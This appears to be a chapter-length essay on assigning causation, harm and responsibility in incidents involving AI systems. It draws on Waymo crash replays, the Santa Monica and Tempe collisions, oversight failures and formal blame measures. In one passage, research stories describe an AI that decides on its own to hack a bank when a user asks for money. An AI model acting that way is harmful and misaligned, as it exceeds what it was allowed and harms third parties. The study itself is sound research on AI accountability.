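Definitions of harm have to settle the comparison too, and two groups of researchers do it differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what they describe as the most widely accepted account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They make this a number by choosing a default action and estimating how the person would have fared under it, given what actually happened:

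harm = expected value of max(0, welfare under the default − actual welfare)

The maximum ensures that cases where the default would have been worse count as zero and don't cancel out the harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

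Suppose a patient dies of treatment 2, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0. The harm to that patient is 0.5 compared with no treatment. It is 0.8 compared with treatment 1, assuming the death is not evidence of how the patient would have responded to that treatment. If the default is to follow the clinical guideline, and it recommends treatment 2, the harm is 0.

Beckers and colleagues object to that last result. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a very rare and severe allergic reaction. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, even though the prescription was the right decision.

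Their own definition replaces the default action with a default level of welfare. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and if taking the action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one, with "caused" used as in Halpern's modified definition. If the default level is survival, treatment 2 harmed the patient who died of it, whether or not they would have lived untreated. Even if the disease would otherwise have killed them, the treatment harmed them because it preempted the disease, and we can hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill them. The guideline doesn't affect the result in either case.

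When the default is no treatment, Richens and colleagues' formula assigns zero harm to a patient whom the disease would have killed. Their separate version for such cases follows particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues complain that a modeller could choose the paths to get the result they want. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the sequel to the paper by Beckers and colleagues, adds that one should consider all alternative actions rather than a single default.

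Richens and colleagues weaken the allergy objection by allowing the default to vary with the question. They suggest a placebo as the default when measuring the harm of a medicine, and compared with a placebo, the medicine harmed the allergic patient. The objection is stronger for AI systems that follow a protocol. If the hospital's protocol is "ten milligrams per recorded kilogram" and the protocol is the default, then by definition the model that drafted 1,200 milligrams did no harm.

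But a default level of welfare also needs a justification, and Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for providing one. They describe an AI system that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one that was operable, and the patient dies. The patient's family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have caught it. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy. This is a good defence of buying the system, but it doesn't show that missing the tumour was harmless.

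The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. In another of their examples, a self-driving car meets a stationary car and steers into a safety fence, slightly injuring its driver, Bob. He would have been hurt much worse if the car had done nothing, so if that was the only alternative, the manufacturer can say the harm was justified. Bob says the car should have alerted him and he would have swerved to safety. If the list includes alerting Bob, and he is right about what he would have done, the manufacturer's defence fails.

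### Driving the same crash again

Road crashes suit this kind of comparison because an engineer can reconstruct the speeds and positions, substitute a different driver and calculate what follows. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, first compared its system with the humans who had actually crashed. *Replaying real life* (2021) started from the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them without knowing who would use the results. After exclusions, such as crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, 72 remained.

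Waymo then ran 91 simulations, each with its software in place of one driver. In 52, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move started the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 82% of those crashes, made 10% less severe, and made no difference in the remaining 8%, where another car hit the Waymo car from behind.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that stops at red lights won't repeat a crash that began when a driver ran one. Police had also recorded many of the drivers as impaired. For a tougher comparison, Waymo's researchers built a model of an attentive human, called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues say in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) that no human driver is so consistently attentive.

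The modelled driver works in three steps:

1. Until a conflict arises, it does whatever the Waymo car did, at the same speed and in the same position.
2. It then waits for a response time, which comes from a statistical model fitted to real drivers who had their eyes on the road.
3. It brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, with or without a swerve.

Setting the modelled human's response time takes care. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic often has no clear moment at which to start the clock, so Waymo's approach starts it at the first surprising evidence of a conflict. The response time also affects how hard the modelled human is to beat. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports that Waymo adjusts the strictness of its test by selecting that time, and uses different settings for conflicts with vehicles and for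 conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

Sixteen of the Chandler simulations required an emergency manoeuvre. The Waymo software prevented 12 of those collisions and cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%. The modelled human prevented 10 and cut the estimated risk by 84%. The software did better mainly because it reacted earlier.

The comparison also can't measure whether a human would have driven more or less cautiously than the software, because the modelled human inherits the software's caution. Leaving aside the three crashes from behind, the study included 36 in which the software had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it avoided 20 of these by driving cautiously enough that no emergency arose. In one crash the modelled human did slightly worse than the real driver, because it inherited the Waymo car's speed, the posted limit, while the real driver had been going a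 little slower.

A driver model can also be a poor match for human behaviour. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the two "competent and careful" driver models (neither of them NIEON) in a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. They took recordings of 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in, and replaced the real driver's braking with each model's. One model braked late and crashed in three events where the real drivers had avoided a crash. The other generally braked much earlier than the humans had. A manufacturer's car could therefore look better or worse than "a human" depending on which model it was compared with.

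Driving also provides examples of the other comparisons. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) removed a safeguard in simulation by calculating what would have happened if the human operators in Waymo's cars had not taken over. The 2019 data contained 18 real contacts, and the simulations added 29 more.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, is comparing Waymo's driving software with an earlier version. It opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had updated the software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo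 said the fix was fully in place. That is a bad sign for the fix, but judging whether the new version is better requires knowing how many school buses the cars met before and after the update.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. She reported minor injuries. According to preliminary facts in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between her car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph and braked but hit her.

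Five days later, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the human driver's impact would have carried more than five times as much energy.

The 14 mph figure came from what Waymo called "our peer-reviewed model". Waymo did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON. Waymo therefore compared the car that hit the child with a model driver it had built itself.

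In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, makes the main objection. He argues that the right comparison is a careful human who slows down because children are nearby, before any of them steps out. A driver who had already slowed to 10 mph could not have hit the girl at 14 mph, however slowly they reacted. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) raises much the same question, opening an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

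Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reported that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wanted Waymo to release the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. There is also a dispute about whether the car exceeded the speed limit. The impact was in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, since a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in under two seconds. But this car had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give its speed in the 15-mph zone.

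Waymo's own researchers had already stated the limit Koopman points to. Scanlon and colleagues write that their model does not cover "managing occlusions", which means driving carefully past things that might hide a person, and that its results apply only once a conflict has emerged. But Koopman doesn't give a speed for his careful driver, so nobody can yet calculate whether that driver would have avoided hitting the child.

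Waymo's estimate supports one causal claim, that braking when the car did, rather than when an attentive human would have, caused a slow impact rather than a faster one. It does not rule out the car as a cause of the collision, since the car would not have hit her if it had not been there, and no human driver was about to take its place. If the modelled human was also driving at 17 mph, the estimate does not show whether that speed, rather than a lower one, caused the collision. The estimate is also a single figure, published without a margin of error.

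Waymo's record across its whole fleet can't fill these gaps. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury than human benchmarks. That is good evidence about Waymo's cars in general, but a particular car could still have been going too fast past a school.

### Stating the comparison in advance

An investigator should write down the comparison before calculating its result, because anyone who already knows the outcome can look for a comparison that favours their side. The record should include what replaces the AI's behaviour, which decision the comparison is meant to inform, and when the replacement takes over, since the comparison doesn't test anything before that moment. If the replacement is a modelled human, the record should also state who built the model, whether it represents a typical,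 careful or ideal person, and how well it has matched real people in similar events. The outcome needs a definition too, since "no collision" and "a slower collision" can lead to opposite conclusions. If the replacement is a different step in an AI agent's run, the investigator has to say how the rest of the run will continue.

For the overdose, the hospital might write: "We will compare the model's draft with what a competent prescriber would write from the same record, including the age and the mistyped weight, given the same time to read it. We will keep the pharmacist's behaviour and the alarm setting unchanged in the comparison. The outcome is any dose above the safe limit. We will ask ten prescribers who have not heard of the case to work from the record, and report how many query the weight. We will also report what the old calculator would have done, because the board is deciding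 whether to keep the AI."

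## When does a person who failed to step in count as a cause?

Most incidents involving an AI system also involve somebody who could have prevented them. In the child's overdose, the pharmacist approved the draft without checking it. The overdose would not have happened if the pharmacist had checked, so the failure to check passes the but-for test and counts as a cause.

Many other people also failed to check the draft. If the hospital's chief executive had read it, there would have been no overdose. The same is true of a pharmacist who was on holiday that week and a retired paediatrician who lives across the road. By the but-for test, each of these omissions (failures to act) caused the overdose. The two equations hid this problem only because they have a variable for the pharmacist but none for the paediatrician.

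### Duties and expectations

The usual remedy is to count an omission as a cause only if the person had a duty to act, or if others could reasonably expect them to. Checking drafts was the pharmacist's job, not the paediatrician's, so only the pharmacist's failure to check would count. Halpern's ranking of situations by how normal they are gives the same result, since a pharmacist checking a prescription is more normal than a neighbour checking it.

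The objection to this remedy is that it brings norms into a factual finding. Suppose the hospital adds a line to its procedures that makes the ward nurse responsible for every dose the AI model drafts, but everyone carries on as before. Under the remedy, the nurse's inaction was not a cause of the last overdose but will be a cause of the next one. An employer could make any staff member's inaction a cause by rewriting its procedures.

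Some philosophers accept this and conclude that causation is partly normative. An investigator can avoid the question by reporting duty and causation separately, as in Du and Chen's auditing design. The investigator then uses duties to help decide which omissions are worth investigating, but not whether those omissions made a difference.

AI systems can also fail to step in, as the model did when it did not query the weight (V). A vendor that states in its manual that the product does not check weights could argue that V is no more a cause than the paediatrician's absence. The manual may determine what the hospital was entitled to expect, but a query from the model would have prevented the overdose.

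### Switching off a safeguard

The alarm raises a different problem. Suppose a technician switched it off a month earlier because it kept sounding for no reason. Let T be 1 if the technician did this:

L = T

Y = M and P and L

The technician prevented the alarm from preventing the overdose, which philosophers call double prevention. The technician's action passes the but-for test, because without it the alarm would have been on and the child would have been safe. But the technician did not produce the overdose in Hall's sense, so dependence is a better guide than production when a safeguard fails.

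Unlike the paediatrician, the technician did something, so the investigator doesn't need to ask who had a duty to act in order to limit the number of possible causes. If nobody had ever installed an alarm, the investigator would need to ask, because a great many people could have installed one.

Safeguards that rely on each other complicate the test. Suppose the alarm only rings a bell, and the pharmacist had left the room. Let R be 1 if the pharmacist is out of the room, and suppose the bell is now the only protection:

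Y = M and (L or R)

The alarm was off and the pharmacist was not there to hear it, so correcting only one of these failures would not have changed the outcome. Neither failure therefore passes the but-for test, and whoever is to blame for one can argue that the other would have led to the same outcome. This is another case of overdetermination, and under Halpern's modified definition the two failures together are a cause.

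### The Tempe crash

The 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, involved both omissions and double prevention. Uber was testing its driving software in a modified Volvo, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was doing about 44 mph in a 45-mph zone, and Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The timings come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

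| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
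| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second wait before responding | Looking down |
| About 1 | Waiting | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph |

The software kept detecting Herzberg but could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

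Uber had added the one-second wait, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. Two other rules also limited braking. The software would not brake hard just to soften a crash it could not avoid, and it could increase its braking only gradually. Going by the NTSB's description, dropping only one of these rules would have made little difference to the impact speed. Without the wait, for example, the gentle slowdown would have started just a second earlier. The rules therefore resemble the silent alarm and the absent pharmacist, in that they probably caused a faster impact together but not individually. Uber changed all three after the crash.

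The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. This was double prevention, and Uber played the same role as the technician. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, varying how Herzberg walked in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's stated limit for avoiding or softening a pedestrian collision was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But in a physical test at the speed of the crash, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

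The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the software, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed these contributing factors:

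- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks.
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators.
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of a system that seldom fails.
- The impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

It traced the first three to an inadequate safety culture. The list looks different beside the evidence on what would have prevented the collision:

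| Change | Would the collision have happened? | Place in the NTSB's finding |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | Probably not: she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond | Probable cause |
| The software predicts Herzberg's path | No, according to Uber's simulation of a later version, which braked over 4 seconds before the original impact | Only through Uber's risk assessment |
| Volvo's braking stays on | Probably not | Only through Uber's risk assessment |
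| Herzberg does not cross there | No | Contributing factor |
| Uber reviews the operator's videos | Unclear: it might have retrained or dismissed her | Contributing factor |
| Uber keeps a second person in the car | Unclear: that person's job included taking notes on a laptop | Only through the other failings |
| Arizona vets Uber's testing | Unclear | Contributing factor |

The first four rows are but-for causes, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Herzberg's crossing was certainly one. Her impairment may not have been, since the NTSB says only that drugs were "possibly" the reason she crossed as she did. The oversight failures are plausible causes, but nobody has shown that correcting them would have kept this operator watching the road.

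The NTSB's probable-cause statement does not name the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path, which the NTSB covers in its separate findings. The evidence that this failure made a difference is about as good as the evidence against the operator. The statement lists only some of the causes, a choice influenced by who had which job, and the NTSB says that it does not assign fault or blame. A reader who takes the statement for a complete list of causes would conclude that the software had little to do with the crash.

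### A real chance to intervene

Setting P to 0 in the overdose example assumed that a check would have caught the error. A real pharmacist might have looked at the draft and missed the error. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the person had enough time and information to act, and whether someone in that position would normally have been paying attention.

In Tempe the driver had little time to stop the car, but enough. The NTSB accepts that even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg when the software first detected her, because the car was still on a curve. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet away. The NTSB calculates that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. That estimate seems cautious, because at the speed and braking rate the NTSB gives, the car needed roughly 70 feet to stop, so a driver could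 have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking.

The operator also had the information she needed, since the street was lit and nothing blocked her view. But the software did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking a person after an irreversible action "notification rather than control", and a warning this late is much the same.

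Attention is harder to judge. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises research in which decision aids made people over-reliant and complacent even when they kept formal authority. The operator had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB notes that people become more complacent as automation gets better. This doesn't excuse her, because streaming a television show goes well beyond letting her mind wander. But it makes "an attentive operator would have stopped" a weak defence for a company whose design needed somebody to stay attentive for hours with almost nothing to do.

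The hospital could test its safeguard by adding a few known errors to other pharmacists' queues, at the usual workload and on the usual screen. If nine in ten catch the wrong weight, the pharmacist who approved the child's draft had a real chance to prevent the overdose, but if only one in ten does, the hospital never had much of a safeguard.

### Measuring the human's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. In the simplest case, the machine gives one of two verdicts, Y, and the person then makes one of two decisions, X. The human share is:

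share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the decision, which measures its uncertainty in bits. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's verdict is known. If the person always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the decisions are unrelated to the verdicts, the share is 1.

Suppose an AI tool flags half of all drafts, and a pharmacist rejects 90% of the flagged drafts and 10% of the others. The pharmacist then rejects half of all drafts, so the entropy of the decision, H(X), is 1 bit. Given the tool's verdict, the decision is a 90–10 split, with an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The pharmacist's share is therefore about 47%. With a 99–1 split, it would be about 8%.

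The measure helps identify formal human checks that have no real influence on decisions. But it counts unpredictability as influence, so a pharmacist who judged every draft by tossing a coin would score 100%. It can also miss skill. If the pharmacist and the tool both judged every draft correctly and independently, the pharmacist's share would be 0%, even though the pharmacist would have made the same decisions without the tool.

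*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts by having 60 students play factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a system that was right either 69% or 87% of the time. Half of the students saw lengths that were hard to tell apart.

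| Student's own ability | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The prediction assumes that people make the best possible use of the system. The students in the second row didn't, and they would have done better by following it. An investigator therefore can't assume that a person working with a much better machine had little influence, because the person may have wrongly overruled it.

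Douer and Meyer (2023) point out in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that none of these percentages applies to a single accident, because entropy describes many decisions. For one event, they ask how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and how reasonable the decision was. In their example, a warning system reports a signal that is present 20% of the time. The probability of a signal is 72% based on the system alone, 1% based on the person's observation alone, and 8% based on both. The combined figure is much closer to the person's, and the formula credits the person with 79% of the information. The person ignores the warning, which turns out to be correct.

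Ignoring the warning was reasonable given the payoffs in the example, because the decision would turn out badly only 8% of the time. So a person can override a correct warning, be a but-for cause of the loss and still have made the right choice. The 79% figure depends on the person having combined the evidence perfectly, which an investigator can rarely check.

### How people judge humans and machines

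The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Douer and Meyer apply the term to people whom designers keep in the loop for unexpected events they may be unable to handle. The term only partly fits the Tempe operator, since she probably could have prevented the crash. But she was the only person held criminally liable for it, although the company had removed several other safeguards.

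In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad and colleagues, 2018), participants judged crashes of cars in which a human and a machine shared control. Either could be the main driver, with the other able to intervene. When both made an error, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human. When both drivers were human, or both were machines, the two received similar blame, so the difference doesn't come simply from which one was the main driver.

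Carro and Lagnado found that the result also depends on who chose the harmful act. Their participants rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100 in stories about an AI system and a bank hack. Each effect size below is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Story | Human's rating | AI's rating | Effect size |
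|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack (50 participants) | 42 | 80 | 0.78 |
| User orders the hack; AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 0.52 |
| AI orders the hack; human carries it out | 83 | 57 | 0.67 |
| AI asks for money; human decides to hack | 92 | 25 | About 1.8 |

In the first and last rows, whoever chose the crime got the higher rating, but the gap was much larger when the human chose it. In the middle rows, the human got the higher rating in either role.

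Another of their experiments compared an omission with a knowing release. In one version, the AI's developer found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Participants rated the developer's causal role about the same in both. In the second version, the developer's presence still lowered the user's causal rating, even though the user had left the AI unsupervised.

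Carro and Lagnado describe the evidence for this bias against humans as mixed, citing other studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system. People's judgments of their own part also vary. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants overseeing a drone saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash if they had been given no meaningful choice. An overseer who says "there was nothing I could do" may be describing a badly designed job rather than making an excuse, and the investigator should check which.

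These results describe the intuitions of people reading short stories, and trained investigators may do better. But investigators also rely on witnesses, and a jury that has to divide fault may share those intuitions. The safest course is to list the omissions of the developer, the deployer and the user, and test what each would have changed, before asking people who was most responsible. It also helps to imagine a machine in the person's role. If Uber's backup in Tempe had been a second camera that pointed at the floor for 34% of the drive, investigators would still have called the camera's failure a cause of the crash, but would have spent most of their time on why Uber installed such a camera, why nobody checked it, and why the car had no other way to stop.

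## How can responsibility be divided by degree?

An insurer dividing a payment for the child's overdose wants to know how much each of the four causes mattered: the clinician's typing error (W), the AI model's failure to query it (V), the pharmacist's approval (P) and the disabled alarm (L). Researchers have proposed two main kinds of measure, which often give different results. A degree of responsibility reflects how close the outcome came to depending on one factor, while a Shapley value divides a fixed total among all the factors.

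### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters made the difference. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote did, but every supporter is still a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, because we can imagine five of the others switching sides. To separate the two elections, Chockler and Halpern define:

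degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the suspected cause. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

In the original overdose, W, V, P and L each have degree 1, since the outcome already depends on each of them. In the two-dose case, where Y = M or C, the outcome depends on the model's order only after we change the clinician's order to 0. So k is 1, and each order has degree 1/2.

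The degrees needn't add up to 1. They add up to 4 in the original overdose and to 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of damages. If everyone behind the overdose paid their degree times the loss, the family would collect four times what it had lost.

Halpern calls the definition naive and mentions alternatives such as 1/2^k, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. Halpern also cites some evidence that people assign responsibility roughly this way, though they may also consider how many different changes would make a person's action decisive.

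### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the factors join one at a time, and that every factor yet to join is set to 0. A factor's marginal contribution is the change in the outcome when it joins, and its share is the average of that contribution over all possible orders of joining:

share of i = sum over J of [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J with i) − v(J) ]

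There are n factors, J runs over every group of factors that leaves out i, and v(J) is the outcome when only the members of J are present. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the factors in which exactly the members of J come before i.

In the original overdose, the child is harmed only once all four factors are present, so whichever factor joins last changes the outcome. Each factor comes last in 6 of the 24 possible sequences, so its share is 1/4. In the two-dose case, whichever order joins first causes the overdose, so each order's share is 1/2. Shapley shares always add up to the difference between the outcome with all factors present and the outcome with none, so they seem better suited to dividing a bill.

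The blocked-order case shows the danger. The child receives an overdose whichever order joins first, because if the clinician's order joins first, nothing blocks it and the pharmacy dispenses it. Each order therefore gets 1/2, although the clinician's order never actually left the pharmacy and has a degree of responsibility of 0 because it is not a cause.

This happens because the shares depend only on which combinations of orders lead to an overdose, and those are the same as in the two-dose case. An investigator can correct the calculation by holding D, the dispensing of the clinician's order, at its actual value of 0. The clinician's order then contributes nothing, and the model's order gets the whole share. But this requires the investigator to determine what caused the overdose before dividing responsibility for it.

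The table adds the case of the alarm that only rings a bell, where Y = M and (L or R).

| Case | Factor | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original overdose | Each of W, V, P and L | 1 | 1/4 |
| Two-dose case | Each order | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blocked-order case | The model's order | 1 or 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blocked-order case | The clinician's order | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bell alarm | The model's draft | 1 | 2/3 |
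| Bell alarm | The alarm being off | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Bell alarm | The pharmacist being out | 1/2 | 1/6 |

### Why one order has two degrees

The model's order in the blocked-order case has two possible degrees of responsibility because the literature contains more than one way of counting variables. To show that the overdose depends on this order, we hold D at 0, its actual value. Chockler and Halpern's formal definition counts only variables whose values we change, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

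Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, divide responsibility for a failed project among the people who missed their tasks. They use Halpern's modified definition of a cause and set the degree at 1/k, where k is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed. The model's order and D are two variables, so the degree is 1/2. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, returns to 1/(k + 1) but defines k as the number of variables in the smallest contingency, whether or not their values change, which also gives 1/2. All three conventions agree on the elections and on every other row of the table.

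Even Chockler and Halpern's original paper gives two answers for the standard preemption story, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. The introduction gives the successful thrower a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but a later worked example gives 1. The answer in that example becomes 1/2 again if we rule out as unreasonable a contingency in which the second child throws accurately and still misses.

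In the hospital case, the matching contingency is that the clinician places an order, the model doesn't, and the pharmacy still fails to dispense. That could happen, so a degree of 1 is defensible. But 1/2 is more useful for deciding what to repair, because keeping the child safe would have required stopping both orders. Anyone who reports a degree should say which convention they used.

### What the person believed

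A degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. For people who had to act without knowing them, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In the firing squad with one live rifle, the marksman who has it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be live, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

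Suppose the pharmacist knows that the alarm is off, believes that one draft in 100 contains an overdose, and would catch every overdose by checking. Approving a draft unchecked then has a degree of blame of 0.01. If the pharmacist is certain that the alarm is on, the degree is 0. A lawyer might reply that the pharmacist should have known the alarm was off, in which case the degree is 0.01 again. Given everything the pharmacist knows after the event, the degree is 1. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of these (what the person knew, what they should have known, and what they learned afterwards) as relevant to responsibility.

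Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, replace the degree of responsibility with a difference in probability and make an allowance for cost. If someone did a and could have done a′:

δ = max(0, probability of harm given a − probability of harm given a′)

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is 0 if a′ costs no more than a. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost reduces the person's blame. The person's final score is the highest result among the alternatives.

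In one of their examples, an agent doesn't pull a lever and six people die. If the agent had pulled it, five would still have died, but the sixth person's risk of death would have fallen to 0.2. The agent's blameworthiness is 0 for those five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

Suppose that a check by the pharmacist catches nine overdoses in ten. Skipping it raises the risk from 0.001 to 0.01, so δ is 0.009. If the check takes five minutes and N is 20 minutes, the score falls to 0.00675. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N, which sets how much the checking time counts, is somewhat subjective. The score is tiny because it measures the risk of one decision, so charging the pharmacist 0.675% of the damages would make no sense.

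### Groups and chance

A measure based on a difference in probability can assign no responsibility to anyone. If two clinicians each order an overdose for the same child, and each is certain that the other will too, neither could have changed the outcome alone. δ is therefore 0 for both, although together they could easily have kept the child safe.

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) score each group's blameworthiness and then use the Shapley value to divide it among the members. If two clinicians each score 0 alone but score 1 as a pair, each gets 1/2. They show that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the group's score that satisfies a set of properties they consider desirable.

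*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley approach to agents whose actions have uncertain results. The method requires a model of the possible states and actions, the probability of each result, and the strategy each agent followed. To calculate v for a group, it keeps the members' strategies fixed and assumes that all other agents act to minimize the probability of the harm.

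In one example, two autonomous vehicles approach each other's path at a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

| Vehicles that still don't brake | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first vehicle's responsibility is half of (0.6 − 0.12) plus half of (1 − 0.2), or 0.64. The second's is 0.24. The first has more because it would have been more likely to stop if it had tried. The two figures add up to 0.88 rather than 1, since the ice would have caused a crash 12% of the time even if both had braked. If both brake and crash anyway, each has a responsibility of 0.

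This is a sensible way to leave bad luck out of the division. But the scores depend on the strategies and the odds, not on what happened in a particular run, so they are closer to general causation than to actual causation. The method also fails on the blocked order, because the clinician's order guarantees an overdose whatever the model does and so again receives half of the responsibility.

### Decisions that follow one another

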